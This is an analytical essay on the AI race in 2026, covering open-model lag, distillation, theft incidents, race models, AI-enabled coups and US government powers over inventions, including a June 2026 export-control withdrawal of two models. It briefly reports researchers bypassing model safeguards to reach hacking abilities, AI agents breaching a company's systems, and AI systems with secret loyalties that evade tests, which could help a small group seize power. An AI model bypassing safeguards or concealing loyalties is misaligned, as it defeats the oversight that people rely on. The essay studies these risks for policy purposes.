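Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as well as an open model to the day the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November, 64 days after Fable 5.1 had reached its level. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Because the lag grows by a day each day until the next good release, an estimate made just after a release will look small. There is also no clear trend in these figures. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, while the leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December 2026.

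The lag in cyber ability is longer. AISI measured it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The 4-month figure came from tests of separate skills, and the 7-month figure from simulated attacks on whole networks. AISI had fewer tests of the second kind and trusts that comparison less. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives an estimate at the upper end of the 4-to-7-month range.

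All these comparisons depend on the choice of tests. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against measuring models from different years with a single set of benchmarks, because every benchmark reflects the period in which it was made. Many people who may legally download the largest open models cannot run them. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top score, a larger gap than the headline figure. This gap gives defenders some extra time against amateurs, but very little against a state or a well-funded criminal group.

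Mozilla also estimated that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. That seems unlikely, because some of the open models' speed comes from copying closed ones, and there is less left to copy as the gap narrows.

### Learning from a rival's answers

The most direct way to copy a model is distillation, which means training another model on its answers. A company that sells its model's answers is therefore also selling data that competitors can use to copy it. In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Chinese companies had collected about 16 million exchanges with its models, about 13 million of them by MiniMax. In September it attributed a campaign of 151 million exchanges to Alibaba.

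The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, tried to estimate how much distillation narrows the American lead over Chinese AI companies. According to ChinaTalk's summary, the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which by past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. The institute estimates that distillation closes about half of this gap, or 6.5 months. The remaining gap is close to the average lag of seven months that Epoch AI estimates for Chinese models. This agreement supports the institute's estimate only weakly, because evidence on distillation is scarce and the Chinese companies have other ways to benefit from the leaders' work.

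People also disagree about how good the copies are. A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that distilled models do not reproduce the original's full performance and appear comparable only on selected benchmarks. The next day, Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer always was, citing the cyber abilities of Z.ai's GLM 5.1 as an example.

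Companies have started to resist distillation. When a request to Fable 5 looks like distillation, a weaker model handles it. Anthropic and OpenAI both hide their models' full reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. Hiding the reasoning helps less with programming, because customers have to see the code a model writes and the actions it takes on their machines, and a rival can check copied code by running it.

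Holding a model back therefore protects a lead in a way that selling it can't. ChinaTalk gives the example of American companies delaying every release by six months. If drafting is worth about six months to their Chinese followers, they would lose six months of new models to learn from, and the real gap might stay the same. The example of GLM-5.3 suggests that holding a model back works less well when followers can reach the same ability through general progress.

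### Theft

No theft of weights from a leading American company was publicly reported in 2026, but two incidents in October came close enough to worry the industry. In one, on 9 October, the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of spying on the company's executives. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026) reported that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty.

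The other incident involved Cathedral, a security startup whose researchers said they had entered Anthropic's business systems and reached salary records and internal messages. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details but no model weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of its bug bounty program. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

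A company may guard its model weights better than the messages and meetings in which staff discuss training methods and plans. An outsider who learned only which approach had worked would still save months of experiments.

### The same result from two companies

Near-simultaneous results in mathematics suggest the gap between the leading companies can be very small. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about which algebraic calculations are hard, unproven since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the releases in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Both proofs came with versions that a computer can check.

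OpenAI and Anthropic released their proofs on the same day, but that doesn't prove they found them at the same time. OpenAI may have had its proof for some time and published it when Anthropic's appeared, or the two may have been working to similar schedules. Either way, Anthropic can have had at most a small lead by the time it published, as Merton's account of multiple discovery would predict.

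OpenAI and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster still dispute how the company came to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. On 8 September OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that they can, with speeds becoming infinite under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours. Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and he says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of their unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the preceding two months, and the company says those prompts could not have influenced its model. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) reports both sides. Terence Tao recorded in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026) that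 Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof of breakdown without any outside force on 20 November.

If Buckmaster is right, a rumour about a promising method was enough for a rival with thousands of agents to finish first; if OpenAI is right, the discovery was independent. Either way, the original team's lead was short. But mathematicians publish for credit, so these cases can't show how long a company could hide a result if it tried.

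### The race model

A company earns money from a lead while it lasts. Once a competitor matches the capability, it can charge less. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which got equally far. If the technology is dangerous, the leader can also use some of its lead time to proceed cautiously without being overtaken.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how cautious a leader can be without losing the race. Several teams compete to build a powerful AI system. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of c − s wins. The winner's system causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe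 victory at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards rivals. At e = 0 it values a rival's safe victory as much as its own, and at e = 1 no more than a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader at 0.8 and the follower at 0.6, and let e be 0.5. If the leader chooses complete safety, the follower can win by choosing a safety level just under 0.8. Winning is then worth about 0.8 to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth only 0.5, so the follower cuts corners and wins. To prevent this the leader has to lower its own safety until overtaking no longer pays. With a capability gap of Δ, the follower would need a safety level just below s − Δ to win, and it has no reason to try if

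s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ/e

Here Δ/e is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. The leader still wins, but with a 60% chance of disaster.

| Enmity | Chance of disaster with a gap of 0.2 | Chance of disaster with a gap of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 20% |
| 1 | 80% | 60% |

The e in this formula is the follower's. The leader has to cut corners if the team behind it would take great risks to win, no matter how little the leader minds losing.

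More teams increase the chance of disaster here, because the best two are then likely to be closer in capability. With μ and e both equal to 1 and all capabilities public, the average chance of disaster is n/(n + 1) for n teams, or 67% for two and 83% for five. Knowledge of capabilities also adds to the danger. If no team knows any capability, including its own, the chance for two teams falls to 50%, because a team that doesn't know it is behind has less reason to gamble. Publishing detailed test results would therefore have a drawback, although in practice it also warns the public.

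The percentages mean little in themselves, since nobody can measure e or μ. The model also assumes a single race with one winner, in which safety work only slows a team down. Amodei believes that safety can help a company compete. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes recruits choosing Anthropic for its responsible practices and rivals then copying those practices. Amodei writes that being ahead gives the company more of this influence, but admits that it also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's attempt to lead pushes others to race too, and that by Amodei's own account the company could set an example from second place.

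### Anthropic's delay

In September 2026 Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was meant to improve security and alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour matches human values and intent. WPXI quotes him as saying the delay is "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

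A six-week delay would be a large part of a two- or three-month lead over a rival. But the delay affects only the start of one training run, and Anthropic's other research continues. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that models AI progress, estimated the effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). The median result is that dangerous capabilities arrive only two to three days later, although Lifland thinks the true delay would be slightly longer.

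Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time) for research on making later models more capable. Lifland expects this rule to have a larger effect, delaying full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks if companies kept to it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

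Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model to estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. Research slows little because staff continue to work with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Since both estimates rest on one model of how AI speeds up AI research, their agreement adds little confidence.

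Outsiders can't easily confirm the delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see training begin. Tech Trenches still accepts that something was postponed, because the company mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October filing for a stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk.

The delay is a small test of what the race model predicts. A company with a lead of a few months gave up some weeks of it while calling on governments to slow everyone. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies said that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow all of them together.

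### Whether one firm should hold the lead

In the race model, the danger comes from competitors close behind, so a long lead in careful hands looks attractive. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a danger that this model leaves out. People who seized power in the past needed the cooperation of many others, including soldiers and officials, who could refuse. If AI systems can do their work, a small group may be able to seize power without them. The paper's main concerns are AI systems loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties that tests don't detect, and exclusive access by a few people to the strongest capabilities in areas such as weapons development, strategy and cyberattack.

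A company that keeps a model fully secret or uses it only internally has exclusive access to it, and a company that restricts release chooses the few others who get access. The gaps measured in 2026 seem too short for one company to dominate a country. But a lead of a few months matters more when progress is faster. If Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as a year ago, it now makes as much progress in three months as it did then in six, and a company whose models automate its research could pull further ahead before anyone noticed.

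Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend sharing strong capabilities among several independent parties, inspecting for hidden loyalties, and setting rules against helping with coups. The AI Futures Project has proposed something similar on a larger scale. Its plan, described in Axios' *First look* (2026), is to delay superintelligence until 2040, partly by making companies more open and spreading power across more companies and countries.

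The usual reply is that more holders mean more misuse. Suppose that each holder of a dangerous model independently has a 2% chance per year of misusing it or letting someone else do so. The yearly risk of at least one misuse is 2% with one holder, 18% with ten and 87% with a hundred. An open-weight release raises the risk further, because nobody can count the holders or take the model back. But these figures measure only the chance of misuse, not its severity. A permanent seizure of power is far worse than a criminal's cyberattack, and a defender with the same model can repair some of the damage from the attack.

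The disagreement is smaller when the question of who may use or inspect a model is separated from the question of who is racing to build the next one. A company can give a court, a legislature or an outside evaluator access to its strongest model, which lets more people check what it is doing without adding a competitor to the race. Anthropic has begun to let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access employees have. The evaluators can report what they see, but the company still decides who else may use the model.

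## How governments take control of private inventions

A company can decide who uses its technology only while its government allows it. In the United States, officials can order an inventor who applies for a patent to keep the invention secret, treat information about nuclear weapons as secret no matter who produced it, make a company fill defence orders before all others, and stop a technology from reaching foreigners. These powers come from separate laws, not all of which entitle the inventor or company to compensation.

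| Power | What triggers it | What the holder must do | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent secrecy order | A defence agency decides that disclosure would harm national security | Tell nobody about the invention and file no patents abroad | Damages, if the holder can prove them |
| Atomic secrecy | The information concerns nuclear weapons or nuclear fuel | Keep it from anyone without clearance | An award, on application |
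| Defense Production Act | The president finds an order necessary for national defence | Fill that order before others | The normal price |
| Export controls | The Commerce Department requires a licence | Keep the technology from foreigners until the licence arrives | None |

### Patent secrecy orders

A secrecy order forbids an inventor from disclosing an invention. The United States issued such orders in both world wars, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 made the power permanent. Szilard had asked the British government to keep the chain-reaction patent secret, but an American inventor may receive an order without asking for one or knowing that the law exists.

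Patent office staff screen every application and pass anything that looks sensitive to the defence agencies. Only a few dozen of the office's 10,000 or so employees do this screening, according to a former commissioner of patents quoted in IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners' Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025). If a defence agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the office must issue a secrecy order. If the government has a property interest in the invention, the agency need only conclude that disclosure might harm national security.

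The list of sensitive subjects is classified, so a private inventor gets little warning. Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, points out that the most recent version the public can read dates from 1971 and includes solar generators and inflatable boats alongside chemical weapons.

Anyone who wilfully breaks a secrecy order risks a $10,000 fine and two years in prison, and may lose both the patent and any claim to compensation. An order lasts one year, but the agency can renew it indefinitely. The inventor can appeal to the secretary of commerce but can't ask a court to lift the order, according to patent attorney Hansen's *Your patent sucks* (2026). USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) describes a milder type of order that lets the holder use the technical data widely and file in certain countries, and a stricter type that puts the invention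 under the same rules as other classified material.

An inventor has a right to compensation once the application would otherwise have earned a patent. Unless the agency and the inventor agree on a full settlement, the agency can pay at most 75% of what it considers fair, and the inventor has to sue for the rest. Proving the loss is hard because an inventor who may not show the invention to anyone has no customers or investors to call as witnesses. Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951* describes the case of an inventor named Constant, who claimed to have lost financing and licensing deals. The court accepted that such losses could qualify, but after the trial it awarded nothing because the evidence was speculative.

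The number of secrecy orders in force has risen every year since 2020, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* and, for 2025, Hansen.

| Fiscal year | Orders in force at year's end | Net change | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | +37 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | +61 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | +81 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | +98 | 25 |
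| 2024 | 6,471 | +316 | 0 |
| 2025 | 6,543 | +72 | 18 |

The jump in 2024 came from 356 new secrecy orders. The Navy and the Air Force requested 281 of them, and none was imposed on a private inventor. Most orders cover work that the government funded or did itself, but the share varies considerably. In 2020 and 2021, private inventors received nearly half of the new orders.

The law applies only to people who apply for a patent. This leaves a large gap, because a firm that relies on trade secrecy never submits its invention to the examiners. Nestor sees another weakness in the changes to patent law since 2013, which give inventors more room to disclose an invention before they file, especially abroad. A later secrecy order can't take back what they have already published.

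### What 11,000 wartime orders did to invention

The best evidence on the effects of secrecy orders comes from the Second World War. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied a programme that issued about 11,200 orders from July 1940, roughly one for every 25 patent applications filed. Between 2005 and 2015 the rate was about one in 5,000. Reviewers from four agencies read the sensitive applications. One recommendation was enough to impose secrecy, but all four agencies had to agree to lift it, and inventors could not appeal. On 30 November 1945 the government cancelled nearly all the orders. Fewer than 800 remained by the end of the year, most of them on nuclear energy.

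Simply comparing secret and open patents would have been misleading, because the reviewers picked important inventions to keep secret. Later patents cited the secret ones more than one and a half times as often as they cited typical patents from the same field and year. Gross therefore compared inventions and firms heavily affected by secrecy with others only lightly affected. The study left out the Manhattan Project's patents, which stayed secret after the war.

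To measure the effect on firms, Gross calculated the share of each firm's wartime patent applications in a given field that came under secrecy orders, then checked whether the firm filed any patents in that field during five-year periods before and after the war. Every firm in the main comparison had at least one secrecy order and had held patents before 1940. The larger that share, the more likely the firm was to stop patenting in the field, and some firms stopped patenting altogether. The effect lasted until at least 1960 and came mostly from firms with fewer than 20 pre-war patents and from firms without government research contracts.

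The fall in patents may mean that firms invented less, or only that they had begun to rely on trade secrecy. Gross leans towards less invention, because large firms would have found it easier to switch to trade secrecy, yet they reacted less than smaller firms. If firms did switch, the secrecy orders drove some of them away from the patent system, which the government uses to find sensitive inventions.

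Secrecy also held back people who might have built on the hidden work. An invention filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years, but one filed in mid-1945 stayed secret for only a few months. Gross compared both with open patents from the same year and technical class. Among firms without government research contracts, the secret patents of 1945 were nearly 15% more likely than those of 1940 to receive at least one later citation. Firms with such contracts showed no effect, perhaps because they could get permission to share inventions with military suppliers, and the full sample showed no clear effect either. Firms' citations of their own patents did not depend on the length of secrecy, which suggests that outsiders cited the patents less because they lacked information about them. The gap appeared mainly in patents filed three or four years after the original and then faded, so secrecy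 delayed other inventors but did not permanently keep them from using the ideas.

The evidence on commercial use is more limited. Gross searched the product catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer, for 572 chemical terms that first appeared in wartime patent titles. The catalogues contained about 10% of the terms from ordinary patents. They contained almost none of the terms from secret patents in 1944 and 1946, but the difference had disappeared by 1949. This suggests that secrecy kept products off the market for a few years, although the test covers only one company and customers may have been able to buy substitutes.

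Gross tested whether the orders kept the technology hidden by tracking new words from patent titles through the text of other patents and millions of scanned books. Words from secret patents were no more common than words from open ones until 1945, when most of the orders ended. They then became noticeably more common and stayed so. Wartime classification was probably responsible for some of the earlier secrecy. The test also can't detect espionage, since a spy's report to Moscow would not have been published.

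The orders therefore seem to have kept technology unpublished and to have harmed mainly small firms with no government customer. An inventor with a new dual-use method and no defence contract is in much the same position as these firms.

### Atomic secrets and the SILEX process

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricts information whether or not anyone applies for a patent. It created a category called Restricted Data, which covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of fissile material, and the use of that material to generate energy. Such information is secret from the moment of its creation, even if a private citizen works it out without seeing a government document. Lawyers call this doctrine "born secret". Restricted Data stays secret unless an official decides to release it, whereas most other information becomes secret only when an official classifies it.

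Congress kept the category when it opened nuclear power to private firms in 1954. Nobody can patent an invention that is useful only in atomic weapons, though its inventor can ask the government for an award. Someone who discovers a new way to produce fissile material must report it within 180 days or describe it in a patent application.

It is uncertain how far the government can enforce this against people who never had access to its secrets. In 1979 it persuaded a court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that the journalist Howard Morland had pieced together from public sources and interviews. About six months later a newspaper published similar information, and the government dropped the case before a higher court could rule on the doctrine.

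The clearest application to a private company involved uranium enrichment. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that most reactors and uranium bombs need in higher concentration. In the 1990s Silex Systems, a small Australian company, developed a way to separate it called SILEX (separation of isotopes by laser excitation). The lasers are tuned to excite molecules that contain uranium-235 and leave the rest largely unaffected. A SILEX plant might be compact and use little electricity, which would make a secret one hard to find.

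The United States and Australia signed an agreement on Silex's uranium enrichment technology in 1999, and in 2001 the US Department of Energy classified it as Restricted Data. This seems to be the only time the American government has given privately developed technology that classification. Silex still owned the process and could license it to companies with cleared staff and secure buildings, and General Electric took a licence in 2006. American regulators approved a commercial plant in North Carolina in 2012, but General Electric's joint venture never built it, largely because demand for enriched uranium had fallen.

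Silex already wanted to keep its method from competitors, and classification backed its confidentiality agreements with the threat of prison. But the company could no longer freely choose its partners or publish results that might attract them. A firm whose business depends on keeping its method secret may accept that trade, at least if the government lets it keep working.

### Orders to supply and limits on export

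The Defense Production Act of 1950 regulates output more than information. The president can require a company to accept defence orders and fill them before its other work, and can direct how it allocates materials, services and facilities. The company charges its normal price, and the act protects it from lawsuits by customers whose deliveries arrive late. Wilful refusal can lead to a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison.

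This power is suited to factories that already make what the government wants. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company can normally reject an order for something it doesn't supply, so an inventor who has a method but no products has some protection. It is less clear whether a modified version of an existing product, such as an AI model without some of its safeguards, counts as something the company supplies.

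The government can also use the act to find out what a company has. In 2023 President Biden issued an order under the act that required developers of the largest AI models to report their safety tests and how they protected the models' weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Export controls restrict who may receive a technology. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends controlled goods, software or technical information abroad. Sharing such information with a foreign citizen inside the United States can also count as an export, so a company may need a licence to share it with its own foreign engineers. The law provides no compensation for lost sales, and a wilful violation can lead to up to 20 years in prison.

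The department usually publishes lists of what it controls, but it can write to one company privately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department uses these "is informed" letters to tell a company it needs a licence for particular dealings. It has sent them fairly regularly to American makers of chips and chip-making equipment about named customers in China. This is the quickest of these powers to use because a letter takes effect without a public rule.

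### The withdrawal of two AI models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an "is informed" letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States, could have access to either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic could not check the nationality of its users at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

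Another American company had told officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards and access the models' full hacking abilities. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* tentatively identifies that company as Amazon. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too.

The letter relied on two legal grounds: the department's power to control emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule about goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the department a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for using that concern to require a licence for every foreigner in every country.

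It is also doubtful that the law covers access to a model at all. A customer who types a question into Fable receives an answer, while the model stays on the company's servers. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had told companies that this kind of remote software use was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend the law to remote access, which implies that some legislators thought the law did not already cover it. The department could have argued that the answers themselves were exports, but the Harvard Law Review notes that the letter named the models and did not mention answers. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

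On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos 5. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, and Anthropic restored both models. Because the order lasted less than three weeks, it left the main legal questions open. The government's motive is also disputed, because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February after a disagreement over military use.

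### The voluntary testing framework

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes a government review of up to 30 days that focuses on advanced cyber abilities and other security concerns. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*. The National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models the framework covers. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objects that this leaves the government's established model-testing body in a supporting role.

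The government says companies take part by choice. The executive order states that it authorises no mandatory licensing or clearance of new models, and officials say the framework balances American leadership in AI with protecting critical infrastructure.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and shared their names with officials. The administration approved a general release in July. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* also calls the framework coercive in practice, because officials have shown they can take a model off the market with a letter. Stratfor's *Laissez-Faire Licensing* reports that OpenAI said this kind of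 government access process should not become the long-term default.

The argument is persuasive about OpenAI, which would have been reckless to ignore a request two weeks after its rival had lost two products, but less so about Anthropic. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in collaboration with the government, and the framework's terms did not yet exist, so the letter can't have been punishment for refusing to take part. The real test of whether the system is voluntary would be a company turning down a review and releasing its model anyway, and no company is known to have done that.

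An ordinary licensing law would include published standards, deadlines and a right of appeal. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but kept it secret, so a company can't know in advance what would satisfy the reviewers. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises a similar complaint by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent law on when to use it. Some critics want the government to go further. Another article in Just Security supports the planned tests but argues that the review should be binding, and notes that the president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett had suggested vetting models "just like an FDA drug". The Center for American Progress also accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model, if Congress sets the conditions and courts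 can review the decision.

### China's military-civil fusion

China's government makes a broader claim on private companies. Under its policy of military-civil fusion, which Xi Jinping raised to a national strategy in the mid-2010s, civilian and military organisations are supposed to share technology, staff and facilities with each other. A central commission under Xi has overseen the policy since 2017. Much of the policy works through incentives, including state investment funds, joint laboratories and military contracts open to private bidders.

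China backs these incentives with legal duties. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work, and a defence mobilisation law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian property in an emergency, with compensation. Like the American system, Chinese patent law provides for secret treatment of inventions that affect national security and requires a security check before an inventor files abroad.

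In practice, a company that objects can do more in America than in China. An American customer could sue over the June order within weeks, and a think tank could denounce the testing framework in public. A Chinese company is unlikely to win such a case against the central government, and the Communist Party often has its own committee inside the firm. Fusion is incomplete, however. State-owned arms makers have long-standing ties with the armed forces, and private firms have complained about slow security clearances. A Chinese inventor with a secret method is probably less able to refuse the state than an American one, but the state still has to find out about the method and recognise its value.

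### How secrecy affects the chance of intervention

A government will take control of a technology only if it knows about it and thinks control is worth the trouble. Successful secrecy makes officials less likely to know about a technology but more likely to act if they find out, because controlling something that everyone already has achieves very little. During the Second World War, American agencies could lift a secrecy order once the enemy had comparable technology. The 2018 export law requires officials to consider how far other countries have developed a technology before they control it. Officials also have more reason to act if only one firm has the capability, because an army that wants it can't go to another supplier.

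Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government takes control of 80% of the exclusive technologies it discovers and 20% of those that rivals share. A firm that openly sells products made by an exclusive method faces an 80% chance of intervention. If it published the method and rivals caught up, the chance would drop to 20%. Hiding the technology completely mostly postpones intervention in this example. If officials have a 10% chance of discovering the technology each year, the chance of intervention is 8% within one year and 52% within ten, provided that nobody else develops it in the meantime.

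Officials also have to believe what they learn, as Szilard found with the British Admiralty and the Wright brothers with the US War Department. They may ignore a secretive firm for years, then react very quickly once it proves what it can do.

The events of June 2026 suggest that a firm's visibility can matter more to whether a government takes control of its technology than whether the firm is the only one developing it. Anthropic had only a small lead over OpenAI, but it had publicly described in detail how dangerous its models could be and had put one of them on general sale. This is a single case, and the company's bad relations with the Pentagon may have contributed.

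The order took effect the same day because only Anthropic could switch the models off. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 that summer, and after that no order to any company could have withdrawn them. When a firm keeps its method secret, its own government can control the technology much more easily because it has to deal with only one company.

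## Why civilian developers overlook military uses

Someone has to recognise a military use before anyone can keep it secret, refuse it or regulate it. Developers know a new technology best, and some see its military uses early. Szilard thought of an atomic explosion years before the discovery of fission, and the Wright brothers offered their aeroplane to armies almost from the start. But many other civilian developers seem to give little thought to military uses.

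When people say that a developer "overlooked" a military use, they may mean that the developer never thought of it, thought of it but considered it remote, expected it but regarded preventing it as someone else's job, or expected it and went ahead anyway.

| Case | What the developer thinks | What might change the developer's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Not seen | Nothing, because the question has not come up | Someone asking the question |
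| Seen but thought remote | It is many years away, or will never work | A better estimate, updated as evidence arrives |
| Seen but left to others | Governments or users should prevent it | A clear rule about who is responsible |
| Seen and accepted | The benefits are greater, or refusing is pointless | Different incentives, or a legal limit |

A lecture on misuse won't help if a developer already expects the military use and has decided to go ahead. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer overlooked a military use or accepted it, because they know only what the developer did and said. Someone who knowingly accepted the use may later prefer to call it unforeseeable.

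### The physicists of 1939

*Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens 1986) studied how people reacted in 1939 to the discovery of fission, using letters, newspapers, journals and a questionnaire sent to scientists decades later. Anyone who followed the news that year could have known that an atomic bomb was conceivable. An article of 11 February seems to have been the first to connect fission with explosives in print, though it told readers to discount prophecies that the world might be blown to bits. At the American Physical Society's meeting in Washington in late April, Niels Bohr said that a chain reaction in pure uranium-235 could destroy everything for miles around a laboratory. A week later the *New York Times* reported that a tiny amount of uranium could blow a hole 100 miles wide.

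Physicists said much less about what such a weapon would mean. Badash and colleagues found no record of anyone at the Washington meeting objecting to a weapon of such power or asking whether physicists should work on one. The Swiss physicist Auguste Piccard called fission a "diabolical discovery" that year, but few others took up the subject.

The main reason was that the bomb seemed remote, because nobody knew how to separate enough of the scarce uranium-235. Bohr told colleagues in April that making a bomb would take the entire efforts of a country, and concluded that nobody would do it. The Manhattan Project showed that he was roughly right about the effort but wrong that no country would make it. Many physicists assumed that if anyone built a bomb, it would be the next generation.

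They had also heard such predictions for almost forty years. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy described the earth as a storehouse of explosives awaiting a detonator, and H. G. Wells put atomic bombs in a 1914 novel. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist, dismissed talk of using atomic energy as "moonshine". His scepticism was reasonable, because every known way of breaking up a nucleus consumed more energy than it released. Nobody had expected that a nucleus might split into two large pieces.

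Fission removed that objection, but physicists then pointed to the difficulty of separating uranium-235. In the spring of 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees at the University of Birmingham, calculated that a bomb needed only a few kilograms of it, not the tons others had assumed. For the second time in about a year, an unexpected result had overturned a sensible estimate. A reasonable judgement that a weapon is remote may therefore be badly out of date a few months later.

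Badash and colleagues add that scientists were not trained to consider the consequences of their work. Their profession taught them to stay close to the data and distrust speculation, and they were no better than other people at predicting the future. At the California Institute of Technology, Charles Lauritsen and William Fowler regarded fission purely as a scientific problem and continued their research on lighter elements.

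Some scientists also believed that they were not responsible for how science was used. In 1939 most people who thought about the matter would have said that a scientist's social responsibility began when basic research became applied. Rutherford argued in a 1936 lecture that when people used science for bad ends, the fault lay with the community for failing to control them. He doubted that even imaginative scientists could usually foresee the effects of a discovery, and suggested that the government set up a "Prevision Committee" to look for discoveries that might harm the public. But by the time applied work begins, the important information may already be public. Joliot-Curie's count of the neutrons released by fission was basic research, and it prompted governments to start weapons programmes.

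Others had thought about the bomb and accepted it, mainly because they feared that Germany would build one first. The British novelist and scientist C. P. Snow wrote just before the war that people could not be trusted with such a weapon. But if it was possible, he wrote, America had to make it before Germany did. He saw "no ethical problem", because every large laboratory would reach the same results.

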